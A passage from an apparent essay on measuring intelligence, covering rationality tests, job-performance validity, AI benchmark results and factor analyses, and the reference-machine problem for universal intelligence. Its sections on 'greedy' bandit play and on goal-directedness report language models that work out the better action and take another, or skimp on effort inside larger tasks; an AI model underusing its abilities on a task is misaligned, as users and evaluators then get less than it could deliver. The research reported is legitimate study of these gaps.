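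The higher figure surprised Ritchie (2017), who reviewed the book, because a few verbal tests accounted for nearly half the variation in a test that was supposed to capture what intelligence tests ignore. (Ritchie also writes that the two share "over two thirds" of their variance, which seems to confuse the correlation with its square.) Scattered Thoughts reasonably replies that reading comprehension correlates with IQ at 0.6 to 0.7, yet people still find the word "dyslexia" useful for describing high intelligence combined with poor reading.

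In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) gave 331 people ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rational thinking. They used a statistical method that estimates what several tests have in common and so removes much of the error in each. Some, but not all, of the rationality tests drew on a common ability, which correlated with general intelligence at 0.54.

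| Measure of rational thinking | Correlation with intelligence | Variation accounted for | Share of people above average on one who are below average on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reasoning tasks (Stanovich and West) | 0.20 to 0.35 | 4% to 12% | 39% to 44% |
| Short form of the rationality test | 0.50 | 25% | 33% |
| Common ability behind several tests (Burgoyne and colleagues) | 0.54 | 29% | 32% |
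| Full rationality test | 0.69 | 48% | 26% |

Even with the highest correlation, about a quarter of people with above-average intelligence would be below average in rational thinking. But the lower correlations come from short or single tests, so they are weaker evidence that the two abilities are nearly independent.

Ritchie also complained that the book did not check whether rationality scores predict anything that intelligence scores don't. Burgoyne and colleagues cite some evidence from earlier research that used a different test. People who did badly on measures of decision-making reported more bad outcomes in life, even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems.

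These tests may add something partly because they measure inclination as well as ability. In one famous problem, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20, so the answer is 5p. The arithmetic is easy, and people who get it wrong have mostly failed to check their first thought. Large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard made this mistake. Burgoyne and colleagues quote the psychologist Jonathan Evans on the difference between what people "are able to do and what they are inclined to do".

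Ability still matters a good deal. In *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, scores on a test of this kind correlated with intelligence at 0.62. But in trials of the long rationality test, people's self-rated open-mindedness was a better predictor of their total scores than their results on the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

All of these tests involve answering questions, so they tell us more about how intelligence relates to good reasoning than about how it relates to success. Scattered Thoughts adds that anyone with the relevant education can see what most of the questions are testing. Someone who applies the laws of probability when a question plainly calls for them may not notice that they also apply to a decision about their own pension.

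### How well test scores predict performance at work

Job performance measures achievement more directly, though the employer chooses the goals. In 1998, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, which accounts for 26% of the variation in performance. Researchers cited this estimate thousands of times, but in 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reduced it to 0.31, or about 10% of the variation, for reasons they explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023).

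They mainly objected to a correction for range restriction. Suppose test scores correlate with performance at 0.50 among all applicants, and a firm hires only those who score in the top half. Among the people it hires, the correlation will be only about 0.33, because their scores differ less. Researchers can reverse this calculation to recover the 0.50. But suppose a second firm never used the test, its staff's scores vary as much as its applicants' scores, and they correlate with performance at 0.33. That figure is already correct, and the correction would wrongly raise it to 0.50.

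Sackett and colleagues argue that researchers made this mistake for decades. Those researchers calculated the correction from studies that tested applicants, but about 80% of the studies they applied it to had tested current employees, whom firms had almost never hired on the basis of that test.

Newer data suggest an even weaker relationship. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people. The average correlation between cognitive ability and performance was 0.16 before correction. It rose to 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in performance, after the researchers corrected for unreliable performance ratings and, only in the studies of applicants, for range restriction.

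Some psychologists think these estimates are too low. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* argues that most studies of current employees need the correction too, and that many report the figures needed to make it. Even if a firm never used the test, its staff may be unusually similar, because some of the worst performers have lost their jobs and some of the best have been promoted. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett and colleagues reply that they support correcting whenever researchers have the necessary information, but that studies often don't report how the firm chose its employees. Several of the critics continued the argument in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

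Whichever side of this dispute is right, most of the variation in performance remains unexplained. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a review of tests used in admissions, describes one side as favouring corrections of up to 30% and the other 30% to more than 70%. Raising the uncorrected correlation of 0.16 by 70% would give 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. Even the old figure of 0.51 left nearly three quarters unexplained.

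Luck, effort, and supervisors who misjudge their staff account for some of the unexplained part, so it is not all a gap between knowing and achieving. General ability is also different from knowing the job. An electrician who knows a lot about wiring has some advantage over one who is merely good at puzzles. Tests of job knowledge correlate with performance at 0.40 in Sackett and colleagues' estimates, close to the 0.42 for structured interviews, which ranked first.

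A correlation for one job may also understate how well intelligence predicts success across many environments, which is the kind of success Legg and Hutter's definition concerns. Suppose a test correlates at 0.22 with performance in each of twenty jobs, and performances in any two of the jobs correlate at 0.3. If everyone did all twenty jobs, the test would correlate with their average performance at about 0.38, because much of the luck and special talent in each job would cancel out. The test would then account for about 14% of the variation in performance, up from 5% for a single job. Nobody can run this experiment, since few people ever have twenty jobs, but it would test the definition more fairly than a study of any single job.

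### Models that work out the right choice and make another

Such experiments are easier to run on AI systems, because researchers can give the same system as many tasks as they like and read the reasoning it writes down. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied Gemma2, a family of small and medium-sized language models from Google. The main task was a game with several buttons, each with its own average reward, which the player doesn't know. A player who keeps pressing the button with the best results so far may never find a better one, but constantly trying new buttons wastes presses on bad ones.

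A standard solution, called the upper confidence bound or UCB, adds a bonus for buttons about which the player knows little. In a common version, a button that the player has pressed $n$ times out of $t$ has the value

$$\bar{r} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is its average reward so far. Suppose that after 20 presses, the red button has paid an average of 0.6 over 16 presses and the blue one 0.3 over four. Red has a value of about 1.21 and blue about 1.52, so the player should press blue. A button that the player has never pressed has an infinite value, so the rule tries every button at least once.

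Schmied and colleagues told the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out this method, calculate the values and then act on them in 64 games of 50 presses each. The model correctly calculated which button was best in 87% of cases, but when it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases (64% in their introduction), it made what they call a greedy choice, pressing the best of the buttons it had already tried. The greedy choice differs from the calculated one only when the calculation favours a button the model hasn't tried.

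The models also left buttons untried when they played without these instructions. After 50 presses, the two larger models had tried an average of only 6.5 of the ten buttons, and the smallest had tried four. Without writing out their reasoning first, all three tried about a quarter of the buttons. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in the record of past presses, even if its rewards were low, while the largest mostly did not.

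One simple remedy was to have every button tried once at the start. When Schmied and colleagues did this, the largest model did almost as well as UCB. It could evidently choose well between buttons once it had some information about all of them, but it was poor at getting that information, even when it had correctly calculated which button to press.

Training also improved the two smaller models' play when Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward them for the results of their choices. An extra reward for trying new buttons raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Training the smallest model to play noughts and crosses raised its average score against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. Part of the gap between knowing and doing therefore seems to come from how models are trained, and developers can reduce it. Schmied and colleagues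 expected larger models to have similar faults but did not test any.

### Comparing what a model does with what it could do

A low score can mean that a system lacks an ability or that it has the ability and doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure it as

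$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{achievable}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

Each $R$ is an average result. The first is the model's own, the second is what random choices would achieve, and the third is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks, and random pairs average 14 cm. If the model's abilities would allow 17 cm but it builds 16 cm, its goal-directedness is $2/3$. A less able model that builds 15.5 cm, the most its abilities allow, has a goal-directedness of 1.

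Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could achieve by testing it on the parts of the task separately. In the tower task, the model can measure blocks, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. They first asked it only to estimate a block's height, and recorded how far off it was. They then simulated thousands of towers. In each simulation, they added errors like the model's to the blocks' true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded the pair's true combined height. The average of these combined heights is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully in the full task as it did when measuring was the only task.

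All eight models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, and three of the results fell between 10.1 and 11.4 cm. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times but would proceed for now, and then built a poor pair of towers.

Repeating the measurements would have helped. If two blocks are 9.5 and 10 cm tall, a model that measures each once will mistake the shorter for the taller about 36% of the time. If it measures each 16 times, the error rate falls to about 7%.

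Everitt and colleagues also had models divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, while the environment sometimes replaced their actions with random ones or showed them irrelevant extracts from Wikipedia. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made nearly full use of their abilities on the two-tower task, though neither solved it perfectly.

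The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. In an extra test where a tower kept falling down, the models that rebuilt it more persistently were mostly those that had scored well elsewhere. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement did not bring it close to what it could have achieved.

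The method depends on several assumptions. A model might do well on each part but fail to see how the parts fit together, in which case it would lack planning ability rather than effort. Everitt and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that they nearly always had the right approach, although on some tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. A model may also have other aims, such as keeping its answers short because its developers trained it to. A low score would then show only that it was not fully pursuing the goal in its instructions. People make similar trade-offs when they stop work because they are tired.

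*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent's basic abilities, then changed its environment in ways that did not make the task harder. These changes had little effect, but irrelevant features that resembled goals distracted the agent. The researchers also tested whether they could read information about the goal from the model's internal activity before and after it reasoned. Such evidence could help when behaviour is ambiguous, because an agent that has lost track of its goal needs a different remedy from one that represents the goal but does not act on it.

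If we rearrange the formula, a model's result above chance equals its achievable result above chance multiplied by its goal-directedness. Legg and Hutter's measure uses actual rewards, so it combines ability and goal-directedness, although their one-sentence definition refers only to an *ability*. A very able model that is not very goal-directed may therefore get the same score as a less able, more goal-directed one. That score may be enough for predicting what the models will do tomorrow, but it hides the difference that matters most for predicting what they might do after better training or with better instructions.

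### Freelance projects and unfamiliar games

Those experiments used simple tasks and models from 2024 and early 2025. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is much closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

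A project has many steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the result. If a project had 20 independent steps and failed when any step failed, an agent that got each step right about 83% of the time would complete 2.5% of projects. At about 96% per step, it would complete 41.3%. Real projects are less tidy, but the calculation shows how an agent that knows how to do nearly everything in a project can still almost never finish one properly. It also shows how a moderate improvement in reliability can look like a sudden leap.

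ARC-AGI-3, from ARC Prize, relies much less on professional knowledge. ARC Prize's earlier tests presented fixed puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the new version as the first major change of format since 2019. It places agents in unfamiliar interactive environments, where they must explore, work out how things behave, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people take, so an agent that reaches the goal by prolonged trial and error scores badly. The test therefore requires both information synthesis and action, including the exploration that Schmied and colleagues' models avoided.

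When *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) came out in March, people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored under 1%. The paper called the benchmark the only general test of AI agents, as far as its authors knew, that models had not yet largely solved. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified these results, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

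### Why an able system can still fall short

GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ by almost 30 points. The set-up around a model determines things such as what it sees, how it records events and how it enters its actions. A poor set-up can prevent a model from using an ability it has. A very helpful one can do part of the work itself, so the higher score isn't necessarily the more accurate measure of the model, but it does show that the model could achieve more than the lower score indicated. On the standard set-up, Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra.

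Missing tools can have a similar effect. An agent that has to edit a video but can't play it back may know how a good edit should look and still be unable to check its own work. We would blame the equipment if a person were in this position. With an AI agent, it is less clear whether to blame the model or its tools, because developers sell them together and a client cares only whether the video is good.

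An agent can also fail because the success criteria are unclear. A client who asks for a "modern" logo may have a definite style in mind that isn't in the brief. A freelancer can ask, or may guess from experience with similar clients. An agent that produces a good logo in the wrong style may have drawn every conclusion its evidence supported, but failed because that evidence was incomplete. However, noticing that a brief is ambiguous is part of synthesising information, so an agent that could have asked and didn't deserves some of the blame.

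Everitt and colleagues tried to isolate weak pursuit of the goal, which can look just like other causes of failure from the outside. Researchers can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If a better tool or a clearer brief fixes the problem, the model already had the ability. If the agent does each part well alone but takes shortcuts when the parts are combined, it probably isn't making full use of its ability. If none of these changes helps, missing ability becomes the most likely explanation. The Remote Labor Index is valuable because it measures finished work, but a single percentage can't show what caused each failure.

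### Whether the gap is closing

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that language models were already generally intelligent, using a definition that did not require them to start work unprompted. A month later, the leading models could do almost nothing in ARC-AGI-3's environments, which people could solve. By November, two models scored above 70% there. The best score on the Remote Labor Index also rose more than sixteenfold over 13 months. Scores on question-answering tests cannot have risen as much, because a model that already answers half the questions correctly can at most double its score. So the gap between what AI systems can explain and what they can do has become much smaller.

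It is harder to say how much of this progress comes from models acting more reliably on what they know. Some of it must come from new abilities, since inferring the goal of an unfamiliar game takes skill. Schmied and colleagues' results suggest that rewarding models for the outcomes of their actions also helps them act on their conclusions, and AI companies now train models this way extensively. But Schmied and colleagues measured the 21% and 58% on a medium-sized model that is now old, and researchers would have to repeat the experiment with today's models to find out whether the fault remains.

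A client who gave Claude Fable 5.2 ten projects like those in the Remote Labor Index could expect about six to be worse than a professional's work.

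## Whether one number can measure general capability

Some AI tests, such as the Remote Labor Index, measure finished work, and others measure correct answers. A single number for intelligence has to combine these results. It also has to rank any two systems, even when each is better than the other at something.

### When the weights decide the ranking

Suppose one system scores 90 out of 100 on tests of knowledge and 30 on long tasks, while another scores 60 and 65. If knowledge has a weight of $w$ and long tasks have the remaining $1-w$, their totals are

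$$90w + 30(1-w) = 30 + 60w \qquad\text{and}\qquad 60w + 65(1-w) = 65 - 5w.$$

The totals are equal when $w = 35/65$, or about 54%. Someone who gives knowledge half the weight will rank the second system higher, by 62.5 to 60, while someone who gives it 60% will rank the first higher, by 66 to 62. They can disagree about which system is more capable even if they agree about everything each one can do.

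A third system that scores 95 and 70 beats both of the others whatever the weights are. Yudkowsky's partial ordering of minds works in a similar way. Such an ordering doesn't depend on a choice of weights, but it can't rank the first two systems against each other, which a single number has to do.

A single number therefore needs weights that somebody can justify. Even equal weights need justification, because their effect depends on how the testers built the tests. Suppose the knowledge test has 100 questions, and 50 of them are so easy that both systems answer them all correctly. If the testers drop those 50, the first system gets 40 of the remaining 50 right, or 80%, and the second gets 10, or 20%. With equal weights, the second system leads 62.5 to 60 before the cut and trails 42.5 to 55 after it, although neither the systems nor the weights have changed.

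### When the reference machine decides the ranking

Legg and Hutter's formula takes its weights from the lengths of programs, which seems to avoid this problem, but those lengths depend on the reference machine, the computer that runs the programs. In the earlier example, environments A, B and C had complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the generalist beat the specialist by 0.45 to 0.20. On another machine, C might have the 1-bit program and A the 3-bit one.

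| Environment | New complexity | New weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 bit | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Universal intelligence | | | 0.54 | 0.30 |

The specialist now wins, although both agents behave exactly as they did before.

A translation program lets one machine run another's programs, so switching machines cannot increase any complexity by more than the length of the translator. Even so, a translator of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

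Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of machine can put almost any agent near the top of the scale. They start with a policy $\pi$, which is any rule for choosing actions that a computer could follow, however foolish. They write $\xi$ for the weighted average of all the environments, which is what AIXI expects of the world before it has seen any of it. Then they construct a special environment $\nu$, which behaves exactly like $\xi$ for as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. The first time the agent does anything else, it goes to what they call hell, where the reward is zero forever. Finally, they mix the two:

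$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.01. Every environment still has some weight in this mixture, so the theory's own rules allow it.

Suppose $\pi$ is "always press the left button", which earns 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while pressing the right button would earn 1. An AIXI that starts with the weights in $\xi'$ is about 99% sure that it is in $\nu$, because $\nu$ has a hundred times the weight of everything else. To this agent, pressing the right button has a 99% chance of earning nothing and a 1% chance of earning at most 1, so it expects no more than about 0.01 from the right button and presses the left one. What it sees next fits $\nu$ and $\xi$ equally well, so it stays 99% sure of $\nu$ and presses the left button again. Leike and Hutter call this starting point a dogmatic prior. The agent will abandon the policy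 only if it comes to expect almost nothing from following it.

If testers use the weights in $\xi'$ to measure agents, $\pi$ scores close to the maximum. An agent that departs from $\pi$ early loses nearly all the reward, and departing late makes little difference because Leike and Hutter discount later rewards. They point out that even doing nothing could be almost the most intelligent policy on some machine.

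AIXI can also score near the bottom. This happens if it has a dogmatic prior in favour of a policy that does terribly on the ordinary measure, because it will then follow that policy. It can also happen if AIXI stays the same and the measure changes. Suppose that in one environment AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If that environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. So AIXI is certain to have the highest score only if the agent and the measure use the same machine.

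Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction, is much less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. When it predicts a sequence of binary digits that follows a computable rule, the number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the reference machine changes that complexity, and therefore the limit on mistakes, by no more than a constant. If the change allowed 200 more mistakes, the predictor might start badly, but those mistakes would be 0.02% of its first million predictions.

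A predictor sees the next digit regardless of its guess, whereas the dogmatic AIXI never learns what the right button does because it never presses it. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can have this problem even in a game of prediction. In their example, AIXI is almost certain that any guesses other than the ones it makes will send it to hell, so it gets only a third of the digits right, while random guessing would get half. An AIXI that cares only about its next reward predicts well, because no threat about the future can deter it.

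This is an advantage for anyone who defines intelligence as information synthesis, but the result only covers how many mistakes an ideal predictor makes on one sequence. We can't use it to rank two imperfect predictors, such as the analyst and the football coach, whose order depended on the mix of questions.

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and nobody would choose one by accident. The 2011 experiment used an ordinary, if very small, programming language and ranked its agents sensibly. But nobody has defined exactly what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to derive an answer from the length of the programs that machines need to simulate one another, but the calculation had no stable solution. Requiring a machine to be close to a familiar one would not rule out the dogmatic one, which needs only about seven extra bits to run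 the familiar machine when $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and someone would still have to choose the familiar machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

### The argument against a linear scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion without the mathematics. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they don't think it can be measured on a single scale. They see no non-arbitrary way to sort the enormous number of goals and environments into types and weight them. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, someone else can build another that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

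Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to treating human abilities as the standard. People can achieve their goals only in a narrow range of places, not in the deep sea or the middle of the sky, and they can't detect electric fields in water. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", which does some things far better than people and makes mistakes that few people would make. On their view, when an image classifier mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle, this shows only that it has a blind spot, much as optical illusions show that people have them. If intelligence were a single quantity, the same mistake would mean that the classifier was far below human level. They also give little weight to a language model's high score on an IQ test, because the test may correlate with broader abilities in people but not in machines.

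Chilson and Schwitzgebel dispute an assumption that people who forecast AI progress often make, that a system must pass through human-level intelligence on its way to superintelligence. They compare this to saying that a climber must pass the three-quarter mark on the way to a mountain's summit, whatever path they take. The comparison requires a definite summit, and they don't believe intelligence has one.

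These arguments are strong against precise comparisons of very different systems but weaker against rough comparisons, because plausible sets of weights may rank some pairs of systems differently and many others the same way. Suppose one system scores 62 on knowledge and 20 on long tasks, while another scores 60 and 65. The first comes out ahead only if knowledge has more than about 96% of the weight, which hardly anyone would think reasonable. Someone who accepts any weight for knowledge between 30% and 70% can't rank the two systems in the original example, but can rank these two.

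Perhaps the best defence of a single number is that a rough average can be useful even if it doesn't correspond to any one thing. A consumer price index combines the prices of bread, rent and train tickets. Nobody thinks these goods share a hidden quantity called the price level, and a student and a pensioner would choose different baskets. But if the index doubles, almost everyone's cost of living has gone up a great deal.

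The average is most useful when its parts rise and fall together. Suppose scores for knowledge and long tasks vary equally, and one person weights them 70% and 30% while another does the reverse. If the scores are uncorrelated, the two people's totals correlate at about 0.72. If the scores correlate at 0.7, the totals correlate at about 0.95, and the two people will rarely disagree by much. Whether the defence works for AI therefore depends partly on how strongly AI systems' abilities are correlated.

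### What a general factor describes

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a general factor, $g$, explains this. Researchers commonly calculate $g$ as the first principal component of the test scores, which is the weighted sum that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

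The share is easy to calculate if every pair of tests has the same correlation $r$. With $K$ tests, it is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}.$$

Ten tests that correlate at 0.4 give a share of 46%, and ten unrelated tests would give 10%.

Weights taken from the data in this way are the ones that best describe how the people tested *differ*. They may have little to do with which abilities matter, so this method may not spare anyone from having to choose weights. Nearly everyone who takes a mental test can recognise a cup, so a question about recognising cups would contribute almost nothing to the factor, even though a robot that couldn't do it would be badly handicapped.

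A general factor therefore describes a population. Nobody can extract one from a single person's scores, and the same tests can give a different factor in a different group. For example, vocabulary and running speed would be strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 14, because both increase with age, but might hardly be correlated among ten-year-olds.

A strong factor also does not show that a single ability produces it. Krakauer distinguishes $g$ as a statistical summary from $g$ as something in the mind that causes the correlations. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that tests instead draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. Suppose there are a hundred independent skills and each test uses fifty of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share about 25 skills, so they will correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component would account for 55% of the variation,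 which is about what psychologists find in people, even though the example includes no general ability.

### Factor analyses of language models

Krakauer applied the same method to AI, with models as the test takers and benchmarks as the tests. Nineteen models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

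Some of this correlation arises because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, much as older children outperform younger ones on most tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the same warning about comparing models released years apart. Krakauer estimated how much each benchmark's scores rose over time, removed that trend and analysed what was left. The first component then accounted for 77% of the variance, so models that score well for their release date in one subject still tend to do so in others.

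Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since companies began releasing models trained to reason at length. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones. Four models are too few to show much, because three components always account for all the variation among them, so the largest must account for at least a third even if the scores are unrelated. Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor among these four models.

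After removing the general factor from the scores on the five benchmarks, Krakauer also found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which is close to what arithmetic alone would produce. The five benchmarks count about equally in the factor, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. If five remainders vary equally and sum to zero, their average correlation is exactly −0.25. The pairs that remained positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate science at 0.59, and school mathematics with programming at 0.53. This suggests a difference between hard reasoning and routine execution, but only weakly, because the sample had only 19 models.

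Krakauer cites a much larger analysis by Ilić and Gignac, who found that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They concluded that "achievement" was a better name than "intelligence" for what the benchmarks measure, because the scores seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems. If so, the scores would be an even weaker measure of the ability to achieve goals.

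Researchers disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with the three that Burnell and colleagues found in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It attributes the conflict partly to the choice of tests. A factor analysis can find only the abilities that its tests cover. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that covered most of what matters in people, but AI may need a different set.

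Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is the analysis most relevant to the difference between knowing and achieving. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores from those of similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and its largest benchmark weights were all positive. The second component was only slightly larger than expected from random data. Models scored high on it if they did well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work in a simulated company, but badly at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title. GPT-5 scored lowest, although it was one of the best models overall at the time.

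| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation for the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer, all models with full data | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same, with the trend over time removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Krakauer, latest models | 4 | 4 | 64% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% |

The percentages are hard to compare because a small set of similar benchmarks usually gives a higher figure than a large, varied set. Still, every analysis in the table found one large component.

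Epoch AI's second component has agentic work at one end and vision and hard mathematics at the other. Tests of general knowledge count for little at either end, so the component does not quite separate knowledge from action. It does suggest that skill at agentic tasks can vary somewhat independently of other abilities, which is a little evidence that one number leaves out part of the difference between the analyst and the trader.

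Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on very different tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. The benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

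The two explanations lead to different forecasts. In a deep world, a developer who trained a model only on mathematics and science could expect it to get better at running a business too. In a contingent world, the developer would have to train it separately for business, and the strong correlations between abilities in past models would not reliably predict what this one could do.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

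The best-known attempt to put AI models on one scale is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They assume that each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$, and that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

The slope $\alpha_b$ is high if scores on the benchmark rise quickly with capability. For example, when the slope is 1, a model with capability 2 should score 73% on a benchmark with difficulty 1 and 27% on one with difficulty 3. A model with capability 3 should score 88% and 50% on the same benchmarks.

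A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores together. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This method makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If an old model was tested on an easy benchmark and a new one on a hard benchmark, the scores of several other models tested on both show how much harder the second benchmark is. Such comparisons are useful because the best models soon score close to 100% on most benchmarks.

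By mid-2026, Epoch AI's index used 41 benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Each model needs at least four benchmark scores. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and a score of 169 for GPT-6 Astra.

Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities, and that they used one to keep the method simple. The method works fairly well, accounting for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. This is partly because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

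The index still depends on which benchmarks are included and how they are divided. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would give it about twice the weight, although the questions would be the same. This is a concrete case of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model X and Model Y. Many of the benchmarks also come from areas that are easy to test, such as mathematics and reasoning. Including more long, messy projects might change the order.

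Existing benchmarks can rank the same models differently. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but in software engineering Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time. The indices use the same scale, so a model with 170 in mathematics does as well on mathematical benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general score of 170. A company choosing a model to write software should therefore pay more attention to the software score than to the general one.

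Lee's figures also show how much the values can change. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 169 by the November issue. Epoch AI recalculates every value when it adds models or test results, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. A difference of one or two points means little, especially between reports from different dates.

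A gap of five points is larger, but it is hard to say how much larger. Under the index's formula, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. If five points doubled the odds on some benchmark, a model that scored 50% would rise to 67%, 80% and 89% with gains of five, ten and fifteen points. Epoch AI adds that, when it launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured by how long they take people. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads GPT-6 Astra by five points, also scored nearly twice as high on the Remote Labor Index, though that is only one pair of models.

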